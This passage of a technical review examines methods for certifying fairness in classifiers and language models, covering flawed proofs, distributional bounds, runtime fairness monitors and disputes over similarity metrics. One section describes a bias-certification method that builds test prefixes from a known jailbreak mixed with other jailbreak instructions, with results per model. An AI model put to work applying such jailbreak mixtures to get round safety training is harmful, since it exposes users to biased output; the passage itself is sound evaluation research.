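Zhang and Sun report no violations for their own networks, but only on test records, not across the whole input space. By the rule for random samples, finding no violations in 200 German records is still consistent with violations for up to 1.5% of future applicants. The claim that the networks are fair at every input therefore depends on the proof.

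### Gaps in the proof

The proof begins with a lemma about a single update. According to the lemma, a network that is fair before the update is still fair afterwards if every weight meets at least one of two conditions. Either the derivative of the output with respect to that weight is the same for all values of s, or these derivatives sum to zero over the values of s.

We can test this with a lender that puts one weight v on the sensitive attribute s, which is −1 or 1. The lender computes the score x + vs − 5 and approves scores of at least 0. It starts out fair, with v = 0. The derivative of the score with respect to v is s, and the two values of s sum to zero, so the second condition holds.

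But training multiplies each derivative by the error on that record. If past decisions favoured people with s = 1, the errors have opposite signs in the two groups, and the contributions to v add up instead of cancelling. Ordinary training would therefore make v positive, even though the condition holds.

Randomised response can prevent this by breaking the link between s and the labels. For a record with attribute s, the average value used in training is qs − (1 − q)s = (2q − 1)s. This average is zero only when q is 1/2, so the program must replace the attribute with a coin toss. If the developers code the attribute as 0 and 1 instead, no value of q makes the average zero for both groups.

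Even with a coin toss, the contributions cancel only on average. Zhang and Sun use batches of 64 records and a learning rate of 0.01. If each record contributes 0.5 or −0.5 at random, a typical first step changes v by about 0.0006. If v becomes 0.0006, an applicant with an income of exactly 5 gets the loan if s is 1 but not if s is −1, so the lender is no longer fair at every input. Later steps tend to pull v back towards zero, since a coin toss does not help to predict anything, but nothing makes it exactly zero.

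In their main theorem, Zhang and Sun claim only that the updated network is "expected" to be fair. They also bound the probability that an update strays far from its average. This bound shrinks as the number of samples grows but stays above zero for any finite number. Yet in the next proposition they say that the trained network is "guaranteed" to be fair, without giving a further argument for the stronger claim.

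The proof has other weaknesses:

- The lemma replaces the effect of an update by a linear approximation. The error is small for a small step, but 100 passes through the Adult data take up to about 40,000 steps, and the proof does not bound the total.
- The program chooses q before training, from the gradients of the starting network, although the gradients change as the network learns.
- Fairify proves that the starting network's decisions do not depend on s, while the lemma needs its outputs not to depend on s. A network with tiny random weights can give everyone the same decision even though its scores vary slightly with s.

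Verifying each trained network would show whether it is globally fair. Zhang and Sun present avoiding this step as an advantage of their method, and Fairify's slow progress on the trained Adult network suggests that verification would be hard. The perfect test results are good evidence that the method makes violations rare, but they do not prove global fairness.

### What the method adds to removing the attribute

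Deleting s gives the exact guarantee this method is meant to provide, without requiring a verified starting point or a change to training. Zhang and Sun did not include it in their comparison. They left out other fairness methods on the grounds that these offer no formal guarantee, but deleting s does offer one for dependency fairness.

Randomised response is unlikely to have an advantage in accuracy either. When q is 1/2 and s has two values, the randomised attribute contains no information, so a network trained with it can learn nothing more than a network trained without it. When q is higher, the network can learn something from s, but only if its output depends on s.

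In the small example, the program can remove the random error by training on each record twice, once with s = −1 and once with s = 1. The contributions to v then cancel exactly, so v stays at zero throughout training and the resulting lender ignores s.

A similar repair works for any trained network. The lender can enter the same value of s for every applicant, so decisions cannot depend on s, even if the network learned to use it. But this again amounts to removing the attribute, and the bonus for certain postcodes remains.

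## Is a guarantee for likely inputs enough?

Verifying fairness over the whole input space is practical only for small networks, and most ways of building in fairness add noise or amount to removing the sensitive attribute. A weaker option is to guarantee fairness only for the kinds of people who are likely to apply.

Wicker and colleagues argue for guaranteeing fairness only on likely inputs. They call global fairness the "gold standard", but note that it requires a lender to be fair even to a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. They also consider it too computationally demanding, since training a network with only 32 hidden units for global fairness can take up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors. Results from global verifiers support their argument. FairQuant found violations in all 32 networks it examined, so a yes-or-no verdict on the whole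 input space could not be used to distinguish good networks from bad ones. Some counterexamples are also unusual inputs, such as the 89-year-olds that Fairify found.

But the billionaire example is a weak reason to limit a guarantee to likely inputs. If a lender requires applicants to be at least 18, a verifier can exclude everyone younger. Implausible combinations of features are harder to list, but a combination missing from the data may still turn up. For example, a recession may bring in applicants with unusual records.

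People with rare inputs also have the most to gain from a guarantee. A classifier has few examples of them to learn from, and treating them badly barely changes its average performance. Individual fairness was meant to protect individuals whom group averages overlook, but a guarantee weighted by likelihood relies on an average again.

### Distributional individual fairness

Wicker and colleagues propose certifying distributional individual fairness, which limits the average of the pointwise violation v(x) after a shift in the data. The requirement is that

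E_P[v(x)] ≤ δ for every distribution P with W(P, Pₙ) ≤ γ,

where Pₙ gives equal weight to each of n people in the data. An adversary may move each person i by φᵢ, as long as the average size of the moves is at most γ, and tries to make the average violation as large as possible.

The adversary's moves are measured by ordinary distance, so they can change an applicant's income. After the moves, v compares each moved person with people who are similar under the fair metric. In SenSR, by contrast, the auditor could turn people only into comparable people.

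A budget of 0.02 is enough to raise the average violation for the toy lender's five applicants to 0.2. It allows the applicant with an income of 4.4 to be moved into the band from 4.5 up to 5.1, where the lender's decisions are unfair. A budget just over 0.06 also brings in the applicant with an income of 5.3, and a budget just over 0.2 adds the applicant with an income of 3.8, which raises the average to 0.6.

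### A box around similar people

To bound v(x) for one person, the method encloses everyone similar to that person in a box. Under a Mahalanobis distance with matrix S, the box extends

ε√((S⁻¹)ᵢᵢ)

on either side of x for each feature i. This is the largest change in feature i that any similar person can have, so a smaller upright box would leave someone out.

The box can still be much larger than the set of similar people it encloses, and the bound has to cover everyone in the box. With two features, if S⁻¹ has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, the set is a tilted ellipse that fills 47% of the box. With ten equally weighted features, the set fills only about 0.25% of the box.

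An upright box is looser than the tilted one that Benussi and colleagues use, but it works directly with interval propagation, which takes about as long as running the network twice. If the output stays between l and u throughout the box, v(x) is at most u − l.

The experiments use SenSR's metric, which assigns zero distance to moves along the sensitive directions. The matrix S then has no inverse, and the box should stretch across the full range of every feature that those directions involve. The paper's formula inverts the matrix anyway, and the paper does not explain how, so it is unclear whether the certified boxes include large changes along the sensitive directions.

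### Bounding the worst shift

Any set of moves within the budget gives a lower bound on the worst average violation. The method starts from random moves and improves them by gradient ascent. At each new position, it uses a PGD attack to search for a similar person with a different output.

For the upper bound, the method enlarges each person's box instead of moving the person:

1. Suppose the adversary moves person i by a distance rᵢ.
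2. By the triangle inequality, everyone similar to the moved person is within ε + rᵢ of the original one.
3. A box of radius ε + rᵢ therefore contains both the moved person and everyone similar to them, so the width u − l over this box bounds the violation.
4. The remaining task is to divide the budget among the radii rᵢ so that the average width is as large as possible.

The second step assumes that both distances use the same scale. The adversary's moves are measured in ordinary distance, so the box must also be large enough to contain them.

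Enlarging the boxes makes the bound looser as γ grows. Suppose the toy lender outputs the score x + 0.4s, with ε = 0.1. No violation anywhere exceeds 0.5. The original box gives a width of 0.6, because income can vary by 0.2 and s adds 0.4. Increasing the radius by r gives a width of 0.6 + 2r, so a budget of 0.1 gives an average bound of 0.8. In one of Wicker and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the upper and lower bounds grew to almost a factor of ten as γ rose from 0.01 to 0.2.

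The upper bound is a certificate only if the method finds the best division of the budget. Wicker and colleagues argue that it does, because each person's width never falls as the radius grows. This makes each width quasi-convex, and they cite convergence results for quasi-convex functions. But a sum of such functions can have several peaks. Suppose one person's width rises by 0.1 per unit of radius, while another's stays at 0 up to a radius of 0.5 and then climbs to 0.8 at a radius of 1. With one unit to share, the largest possible total is 0.8. A gradient search that starts with the whole unit on the first person stops at 0.1, because any small transfer to the second person lowers the total.

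A related problem appeared when they checked the search against a separate numerical solution for 50 people, in 15 combinations of training method and dataset. In six combinations, the search returned a smaller value, by up to 0.033, where typical values were about 0.3. They consider such errors acceptable, but a value below the true maximum is only an estimate and cannot serve as a certificate. They mention that branch and bound, which systematically rules out parts of the search space, would avoid the need for these convergence arguments but take longer.

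### Results on census data

Wicker and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on US census data. The tasks were to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, has a job, or has health insurance, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table gives the accuracy and the computed upper bound for 1,000 test people, with ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.1. The last three methods add a penalty to the training loss based on the average width without any shift, the lower bound, or the upper bound.

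| Training | Income: accuracy | Income: bound | Job: accuracy | Job: bound | Insurance: accuracy | Insurance: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute removed | 82.0% | 1.000 | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.1% | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.995 | 74.3% | 0.639 | 70.9% | 0.899 |
| Penalty without shift | 77.1% | 0.130 | 74.3% | 0.178 | 69.9% | 0.288 |
| Penalty on lower bound | 76.3% | 0.095 | 73.8% | 0.091 | 69.8% | 0.136 |
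| Penalty on upper bound | 72.5% | 0.042 | 72.4% | 0.067 | 68.1% | 0.071 |

A bound of 1 is uninformative, so the first row doesn't show that the networks without the sensitive attribute are unfair. Interval bounds are usually loose for networks trained without them, so part of the improvement in the lower rows may be because those networks are easier to certify.

The strictest method lowered accuracy by 4 to 9.5 percentage points. On the income task, its average bound was 0.002 for the test people and 0.042 after the worst shift. A classifier with such small averages can still make useful decisions, because most people's scores can stay close to 0 or 1 while the steep part of the score, where similar people get different decisions, lies where there are few people.

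The bounds also have a sampling error, because a sample of 1,000 people approximates the population. By the paper's formula, this error is at most about 0.043 with 95% confidence, which is as large as the best income bound. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 18,400 people.

To see whether the budgets were realistic, Wicker and colleagues trained networks on California data and tested them on data from other states. They set γ to the upper quartile of the Wasserstein distances between pairs of states, which was 0.15 for the job task and 0.4 for insurance. The lower bound was close to the worst average observed in any state, and the upper bound was above it. But a quarter of the pairs of states differ by more than these budgets, and the γ of 0.1 in the table is smaller than both. Data differed less between years than between states.

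With the penalty on the lower bound, networks of up to 4,096 neurons took less than an hour to train on a laptop, whereas MILP training took up to ten hours for 64 neurons on much faster hardware. However, the bounds get looser as networks grow, and Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks lenders deploy may be larger than those tested.

### What an average can hide

Like SenSR's guarantee, a bound on the average can hide a severe violation. If 999 people have a violation of 0 and one has a violation of 1, the average is 0.001, but changing that person's sex could turn certain approval into certain refusal.

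If the bound of 0.042 is valid, at most 8.4% of people in any distribution within the budget can have a violation of 0.5 or more, but these people could include every member of a small minority.

The shifts don't solve this problem, because the budget is also an average. With 1,000 people and γ = 0.1, the adversary can move one person by 100 units, far enough to reach almost any input. This includes the three-year-old billionaire, but the billionaire adds at most 0.001 to the average, as does anyone else who is one of a kind. A Wasserstein distance that penalises long moves more heavily would exclude the billionaire, but also real people who are very different from everyone in the data.

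A lender could compute a separate bound for each group it wants to protect. Wicker and colleagues compared the average violations for men and women, and found a difference of 0.000 on all three tasks when the networks were trained on the upper bound. Such comparisons only work for groups that someone has thought of and that have enough members in the data.

### Reweighting the training data

Group fairness can also disappear when the population changes. Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, examined a classifier whose approval rates for the two racial groups in COMPAS differed by at most 0.02. When they gave some people more weight and others less, the gap rose to at least 0.2, even though the distribution of each feature looked almost the same.

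Small changes in how much each applicant counts can make equal approval rates unequal. Suppose a lender approves five of ten applicants in each of two groups. If approved members of the first group and refused members of the second each count 20% more, and everyone else counts 20% less, the approval rate becomes 60% in the first group and 40% in the second.

Mandal and colleagues train a classifier against an adversary who chooses how to weight the training data. They prove that the randomised classifier keeps the gap small under every possible weighting. Taken literally, this means everyone in the training data must have nearly the same chance of approval, because the adversary can put all of one group's weight on its most favoured member and all of the other group's on its least favoured. In the experiments, which allow only limited changes in weight, the gap grew more slowly than for other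 fair classifiers on most datasets, and accuracy fell by at most 5% to 10%.

Reweighting also can't introduce anyone new. However the lender weights its five applicants, none of them has an income of 4.8.

### Checking decisions as they are made

A lender can check the decisions it makes instead of guessing who will apply. Gupta and colleagues built a monitor, Clemont, that stores every input and output. When a new applicant arrives, Clemont searches for earlier applicants within ε who got a different decision. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and lists them for a human to examine.

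The simplest search compares the new applicant with everyone in the record, so it slows down as the record grows. Clemont also offers faster searches for long records:

- A *k-d tree* repeatedly divides the stored people into two halves by the value of one feature, so the search can skip halves that are too far away. Rebuilding the tree after every decision would be slow. The monitor therefore keeps recent people in a separate list, searches that list directly, and merges it into the tree from time to time.
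- A *binary decision diagram*, a compact way to store yes-or-no functions, records which cells of a grid already contain someone. Each cell is ε wide. If the new applicant's cell and its neighbours are empty, there is nobody similar. Otherwise, the monitor compares the applicant with the people in those cells.

When two people count as similar if they differ by at most ε on every feature, the monitor can also split the features among several processors and keep only the people that every processor finds. For images with 150,500 features, running 16 searches in parallel reduced the time per image from 37.7 seconds to 0.62 seconds.

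Records about people are much smaller. On the German, Adult and COMPAS datasets, the k-d tree took between 0.3 and 1.2 milliseconds per decision, and the direct comparison was faster. The monitor does not use the network's internals, so its speed does not depend on the network's size. In tests with images, it monitored a network with 366 million parameters.

Gupta and colleagues monitored ordinary networks from the LCIFR and CertiFair studies. The LCIFR networks had violations in 0.0% of decisions on German, 0.1% on Adult and 1.8% on COMPAS. The CertiFair networks had them in 2.9% on German, 23.2% on Adult and 55.4% on COMPAS. Fair training generally reduced the violations. These rates depend on how many similar people a dataset contains as well as on the network, because the monitor can raise an alarm only if it has already seen a similar person. Some alarms may also involve people who fall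 just either side of a reasonable cut-off.

An alarm proves that the classifier is not globally fair under the chosen metric, but the absence of an alarm is little evidence that it is fair. Suppose an applicant with an income of 4.8 and s = 0 is the first person with an income near that level. The toy lender refuses the loan, and the monitor has nobody to compare the applicant with. If a similar applicant with s = 1 gets a loan a year later, the alarm comes a year too late to help the first applicant. People with unusual records may never have a similar predecessor. For dependency fairness, the lender can do better by rerunning its classifier on each new applicant with every other value of s, which requires no earlier applicants.

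Monitors for group fairness need to store much less, because a few running totals are enough to compute approval rates. The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) update an estimate and its error bound after each event, assuming that the system behaves like a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. According to the overview *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), without any assumption about how the inputs will change, a monitor can check the fairness of outcomes over a finite period but not over an infinite one. A newer tool, *FairMon* (2026), can read a live stream of large online platforms' content moderation decisions from an EU database.

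### Certificates for language models

Language models have too many possible inputs even to list. There are around 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments). *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) calls checking fairness on all inputs "futile", because some prompt will always produce a biased answer. The published version, *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), instead bounds the probability of bias over a chosen distribution of prompts.

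Their method, LLMCert-B, starts from prompts that differ only in a demographic group, such as two requests to complete the same sentence about a man and about a woman in some profession. It then works as follows:

1. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of each prompt.
2. Send the prompts to the model separately.
3. Let an automatic detector decide whether the answers, taken together, are biased.
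4. Repeat this 50 times, and use the number of unbiased results to calculate a range that contains the true probability of an unbiased result with 95% confidence.

One kind of prefix consists of random tokens. Another starts from a well-known jailbreak, a text written to get around a model's safety training. The program inserts instructions from other jailbreaks into it at random and replaces occasional tokens.

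Chaudhary and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024, all since superseded. The table shows results for five of them on 250 pairs of prompts about gender and professions. The last column gives the lower and upper ends of the range, each averaged over the 250 certificates.

| Model | Unbiased without prefix | Unbiased with the original jailbreak | Certified range with mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
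| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22% to 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44% to 67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60% to 83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80% to 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92% to 100% |

GPT-4 resisted the original jailbreak but not all of its variations, so an ordinary benchmark would have missed the problem. With random-token prefixes, the lower end of the range was 92% or 93% for every model.

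With 50 samples, the lower end can be at most 93%. By the same logic as the 3/n rule, a model with no biased results in those samples could still be biased up to 7% of the time. Raising the lower end to 99% would take 368 unbiased results in a row, which would be feasible because a certificate with 50 samples takes one or two minutes.

The detector agreed with human judges in only 76% of cases, and more samples would not make it more accurate. The certificate covers the detector's verdicts, so the real rate of bias may be different. A refusal to answer also counts as unbiased, much as a lender that rejects every applicant counts as fair.

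The guarantee also applies only to the chosen distribution. Ordinary users don't begin their questions with a random mixture of jailbreaks, and a determined attacker would choose the worst prefix rather than a random one. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) makes it easier to change the distribution. It introduces a programming language in which developers describe a set of situations as a graph and draw random prompts from it. The language can express the earlier test for bias, but its certificates are still statistical.

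Other researchers try to reduce the bias itself. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) adjusts the rewards in reinforcement learning so that a model's average reward is the same for prompts that differ only in demographic details. The method improved consistency on benchmarks but provides no certificate.

*COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) offers a guarantee for each token a model generates. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the sensitive words masked, then blends the two sets of next-token scores. It allows only tokens that are likely enough under both the blend and the masked prompt. On several benchmarks, this reduced measures of bias by 30% to 55%.

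The guarantee is that the allowed tokens include the correct next one with a chosen probability, on average over prompts like those used for calibration. This does not limit bias, since a program that allowed every token would satisfy it. The blending is what limits bias. If it uses only the scores from the masked prompt, the masked words cannot influence the choice of token, but other clues in the prompt to a person's group still can.

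## What would a proof for every input still leave out?

Suppose a lender proves that its classifier treats every pair of similar inputs alike. The proof assumes that d, the metric used to measure similarity, is fair, so it can't show that d rates the right people as similar. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, calls the need for a suitable metric for each task the most significant barrier to using individual fairness in practice.

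### When the metric is wrong

The effect of an error in the metric depends on its direction. Let d be the correct distance and d′ the one the lender used. If d′ is never larger than d, then any two people within ε of each other under d are also within ε under d′, so a certificate for d′ also holds for d. Ilvento calls such a d′ a *submetric*. However, the classifier must then also treat some people alike who really differ. In the extreme case, d′ is 0 between every two people, and the classifier must give everyone the same output.

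Overestimated distances are more dangerous. If d′ can be twice as large as d, a certificate for ε = 0.1 under d′ guarantees similar treatment only for people within 0.05 of each other under d. If d′ wrongly counts a difference in sex as a distance of 0.4, a certificate for ε = 0.1 doesn't cover any pair of a man and a woman.

### Asking people who is similar

Ilvento's method relies on a *fairness arbiter*, a person without explicit biases who knows the task well enough to judge who is similar to whom. The arbiter can easily say whether applicant a is more like b or more like c, but finds it hard to give consistent numerical distances. The method therefore asks for as few numbers as possible:

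1. Choose one person, r, as a reference.
2. Sort everyone else by distance from r, using only the easy comparisons. For 1,000 people, this takes about 10,000 questions.
3. Ask how far r is from the first and last people in the sorted list. If the two answers differ by more than a tolerance α, split the list in half and repeat this step for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in the list the smaller distance.
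4. Estimate the distance between any two people as the difference between their distances from r.

By the triangle inequality, the estimate exceeds the true distance by at most α. If x is 0.5 from r and y is 0.3 from r, they must be at least 0.2 apart. But if both are 0.3 from r, the estimate is 0, although they could be up to 0.6 apart. Ilvento reduces this underestimation by using several reference people and taking the largest estimate for each pair. The main results assume that all arbiters agree and never contradict themselves. A relaxed version allows limited errors in the numbers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide.

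Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, fit a Mahalanobis distance instead. One of their methods, EXPLORE, uses people's yes-or-no answers about whether two individuals are comparable. It models the probability of a "yes" as 2/(1 + e^D), where D is the squared distance. This probability is 100% at D = 0, 54% at D = 1 and 9% at D = 3. The method then fits the matrix that defines the distance, so as to make the answers as likely as possible.

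The other method, FACE, starts from whole groups of comparable examples, such as a list of first names. It assumes that group members differ mainly in sensitive attributes, finds the directions in which they vary most, and projects those directions out. FACE makes better use of the data when the groups are uniform, but EXPLORE works better when people disagree about who is comparable.

The error bound for FACE has one part that shrinks as the number of examples grows and another that does not. The part that remains is

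1/(R − 1),

where R is the ratio of the sensitive variation within the groups to all other variation. If R is 11, this part is 0.1. If R is 2, it is 1, which is the largest error possible, so the bound is uninformative. If the supposedly comparable people also differ in relevant ways, collecting more of them doesn't help. SenSR's guarantee likewise contains a term for errors in the metric that more data cannot reduce.

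Some methods need only records of the sensitive attribute, not judges. SenSR's metric for the Adult data, for example, gives no weight to the combination of features that best predicts sex. This assumes that whatever predicts sex is irrelevant to the decision. If women in the data work fewer hours than men, the metric leaves out part of any difference in hours between two people, even for a task where hours matter.

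Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, need only the easy comparisons and allow the experts to make mistakes. They assume that an expert who compares person i with j and k picks j as the more similar with probability

1/(1 + exp(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise comparisons. If the squared distances are 1 and 3, the expert picks the closer person 88% of the time. If the distances are equal, the expert is equally likely to pick either person. The method makes a first estimate of the metric from the expert's answers, then improves it by gradient descent. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true metric as the numbers of people and gradient steps grow.

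To test the method, they generated a random "true" metric for each dataset, simulated the experts' answers and learned a metric from them. They then trained a network with SenSeI under the learned metric and attacked it under both metrics. They measured unfairness as the ratio of a person's loss after the attack to the loss before it. On two synthetic datasets and three real ones (employment, credit card default and diabetes), the average ratios under the two metrics differed by at most 0.6%.

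This is weaker support than it looks, because no human answered a question and the simulated answers followed exactly the model that the method assumes. Half of the ten ratios are also slightly below 1. A successful attack would never produce such a ratio, because it could always leave people where they are. For the 120 people in each synthetic dataset, the experiment simulated about 840,000 comparisons, which would take a human expert about 2,300 hours at ten seconds per comparison.

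Human experts may also share a bias. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, notes that averaging over many judges removes random errors but not systematic ones. If 100 judges each make an independent error of about 0.2, their average is off by about 0.02. If they all place applicants of one race 0.2 too far from everyone else, the average does too. This overestimate is the kind of error that breaks fairness. Fleisher recommends also checking group statistics, which can reveal a bias that shows up only in the aggregate.

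### Fair under one metric, unfair under another

Even unbiased judges can disagree about the right metric. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) gives the example of a college where applicants from group A score lower on the SAT, an American admissions test, than applicants from group B. If the college concludes that disadvantages outside their control lowered group A's scores by about 100 points, it may treat a 1500 from group A as equivalent to a 1600 from group B. If it thinks the gap reflects personal choices, it will compare the raw scores.

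Suppose the college admits applicants with probability (score − 700)/1,000, for scores from 700 to 1600. Let the raw metric be the difference between two applicants' scores, divided by 1,000. Any two applicants' chances of admission then differ by exactly their distance under this metric, so the college satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition for every pair.

The adjusted metric adds 100 points to every score in group A before comparing applicants. An applicant from group A with 1500 points and one from group B with 1600 are then at distance 0, but their chances of admission are 80% and 90%. The classifier is therefore unfair under the adjusted metric, even though it has a valid proof of fairness under the raw one. The college could also add the 100 points in its admission formula, which would make the classifier fair under the adjusted metric. But an applicant with 1500 points would then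 have a 90% chance in group A and an 80% chance in group B, so the classifier would be unfair under the raw metric.

If a college satisfies both metrics, test scores can barely affect admission. The raw metric requires equal chances for equal scores, whatever the group. The adjusted metric requires that someone in group A with 1000 points have the same chance as someone in group B with 1100. Together, they require the same probability at 1000, 1100, 1200 and so on. Between these scores, the probability can rise by at most 5 percentage points before it has to come back down. A college that tried to avoid the dispute by using a distance no larger than either metric would therefore have to give all applicants nearly the same chance, regardless of score.

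### Deriving the metric from the model

Yeom and Fredrikson reverse the usual order by starting with a finished model, working out a metric under which it is fair, and letting people judge whether that metric is reasonable. The metric should be *minimal*, meaning that the model would not be fair under any other metric in the same family that assigns no pair of inputs a larger distance.

If any metric is allowed, the minimal one is simply the distance between the model's outputs:

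d(x, x′) = D(h(x), h(x′)).

If a metric defines the distance between two people as the difference between the model's outputs for them, every model is individually fair under it, including one that openly discriminates. A claim that a classifier is individually fair is therefore meaningless unless it names the metric. This metric only restates the model's behavior, so it doesn't help judge the model. Yeom and Fredrikson therefore restrict their search for a metric to weighted ℓp distances.

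For a linear model h(x) = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, they prove that the unique minimal metric in this family is

d(x, x′) = |β₁||x₁ − x₁′| + … + |βₙ||xₙ − xₙ′|.

The minimal metric weights each feature by the absolute value of its coefficient. Suppose a lender computes the score x + 0.4s − 0.5m, where x is income, s is the sensitive attribute and m is the number of late payments. The weights are then 1, 0.4 and 0.5.

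One applicant has x = 5, s = 1 and m = 2, and another has x = 4, s = 0 and m = 0. Their scores are 4.4 and 4, a difference of 0.4. The distance between them is 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4, which is much larger because the late payments partly cancel the other differences in the score. In general, the score difference can't exceed the distance, because the distance adds up the effects without their signs, so they can't cancel.

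No smaller metric works. If the other applicant had four late payments instead of none, the two records would still differ by two late payments, so every weighted ℓp distance between them would stay the same. But all the effects would then have the same sign, and the scores would be 4.4 and 2. The difference is exactly 2.4, so the model would be unfair under any metric that put these two people closer together.

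People can then discuss a concrete metric. Under this lender's metric, a difference in the sensitive attribute counts as much as a difference of 0.4 in income, which most people would reject. The weights can mislead because they depend on the units. An income weight per dollar will look tiny next to a weight for a yes-or-no attribute, even if income matters far more over its whole range. The weight on s also doesn't reflect proxies such as postcode, so the reader has to recognise those separately. For neural networks, a minimal metric is usually hard to compute, which is why Yeom and Fredrikson smooth them to fit a chosen metric instead.

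### Treating everyone equally badly

A classifier that gives everyone the same result satisfies individual fairness under any metric, but Fleisher argues that a college that rejects every applicant is still unfair, because those who could succeed there have a legitimate complaint. Fleisher also describes developers who take an individually fair system for scoring people's risk of reoffending and raise everyone's score by the same amount without a reason. The differences between scores stay the same, so every certificate about those differences stays valid and a verifier of individual fairness could not detect the change.

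Dwork and colleagues minimise the loss, which would normally prevent a college from rejecting everyone, but this protection depends on the quality of the labels used to compute the loss.

Another reply is that fairness is about comparisons, so rejecting everyone is wrong for some other reason. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that fairness notions should be based on comparisons, and that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence, such as a pair of similar people with different outcomes. Fleisher considers a version of this reply and rejects it. On the philosopher John Rawls's influential account, justice itself is fairness, and many accounts require that a decision be justifiable to the person it affects. Whether or not cases like rejecting everyone count as unfair, a certificate of individual fairness doesn't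 rule them out, so someone has to check separately whether the decisions are any good.

### Biased records and past injustice

Individual fairness doesn't use labels, so it can't reveal that past decisions or records were biased. Binns imagines a bank whose clerks were more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. Suppose a man and a woman with the same income both paid late twice, but the clerk recorded only one of his late payments. A lender that subtracts 0.5 for each recorded late payment gives her a score 0.5 lower than his. If the metric also counts each recorded late payment as 0.5, the two are 0.5 apart, so the lender satisfies individual fairness.

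Binns replies that the bank can correct the metric, for example by adjusting women's repayment records before comparing them. Dwork and colleagues had already suggested adding points to disadvantaged students' test scores. Individual fairness can therefore account for past injustice if someone estimates its effects and decides to correct for them.

For Fleisher, this shows that the important moral judgments are made before the metric is chosen. Suppose one university favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each university is individually fair under some metric, and the definition of individual fairness gives no reason to prefer one metric over the other. Philosophers have long made the same objection to the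 maxim that like cases should be treated alike, because it doesn't explain what makes two cases alike.

A defender can accept this and still value the metric as a way to collect moral judgments. Once people have agreed on some comparisons, a metric extends them to cases nobody has discussed, and a verifier can check that the classifier respects all of these comparisons. Fleisher finds this reply promising, although it gives up the claim that individual fairness defines fairness.

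Such corrections are incompatible with dependency fairness, the property that global verifiers check most often. The college that adds 100 points for group A gives two applicants with the same score different chances of admission, so a verifier could report the adjustment as discriminatory. Fleisher likewise objects that SenSR can't allow for affirmative action.

### The conflict with group fairness

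Individual fairness can also conflict with equal approval rates. Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue this for the case where the similarity metric ignores group membership. Suppose a model's scores are distributed differently in two groups, and a lender changes them as little as possible to make the distributions match. The changes must then depend on the group, so some people with the same features and original score but different groups end up with different scores. These people are at distance 0 under the metric, so no Lipschitz constant allows the difference.

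For example, suppose ten people from each group apply for a loan, and six in group 1 but four in group 0 have an income of at least 5. The lender might reach five approvals in each group by raising the cut-off from 5 to 5.3 for group 1 and lowering it to 4.7 for group 0. An applicant with an income of 5 then gets the loan only if she belongs to group 0. The lender could avoid the conflict by approving everyone or drawing lots, but its decisions would no longer depend on income.

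Many of the methods reviewed by Benítez-Peña and colleagues handle the conflict by adding two penalties to the training loss, one for gaps between groups and one for differences between similar individuals. They find little guidance on how to set the relative weights. Choosing the weights is another moral judgment that training cannot settle.

Binns argues that the real disagreement is about why the groups differ, and that each answer has both an individual and a group version:

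| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric on raw features | Equal calibration: a predicted 70% chance of repayment is equally accurate in both groups |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Equal approval rates |

In the lending example, suppose pay discrimination has lowered incomes in group 0 by 0.6. A metric that corrects for this treats an income of 4.7 in group 0 as equal to 5.3 in group 1. The two cut-offs are then the same on corrected income, so the conflict disappears.

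This resolves the conflict only if the evidence supports a correction of 0.6. If discrimination explains only half of that, a metric that corrects for it still conflicts with equal approval rates. If the lender chooses 0.6 because it equalises the rates, the metric no longer provides an independent check. Binns acknowledges that such assumptions are hard to establish, and says one can also question whether the organisation making the decisions has the right to choose them.

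### Values without a common scale

A metric has to express every relevant difference on a single numerical scale. Fleisher argues that this is sometimes impossible. A college can't decide between Bridget and Claire, who have identical grades and test scores. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, but the college still can't decide.

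Let Alice be an ideal applicant, and suppose that being undecided between two applicants means they are equally far from Alice. Then Bridget is as far from Alice as Claire was before the retake and as Claire is after it, so Claire's distance can't have changed. But Claire's application has clearly improved, so she should now be closer to Alice. No set of distances satisfies both conditions.

The argument depends on treating indecision as exact equality. Ilvento's relaxed arbiter can say that a comparison is too close to call, which allows for a small difference in distance. That would explain why a 20-point improvement doesn't settle the comparison, but it is less convincing if the college would remain undecided after a much larger one. Fleisher also considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking of how similar people are. Such a ranking wouldn't show the size of the differences, so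 it would place weaker limits on how differently a classifier may treat people.

### People and their records

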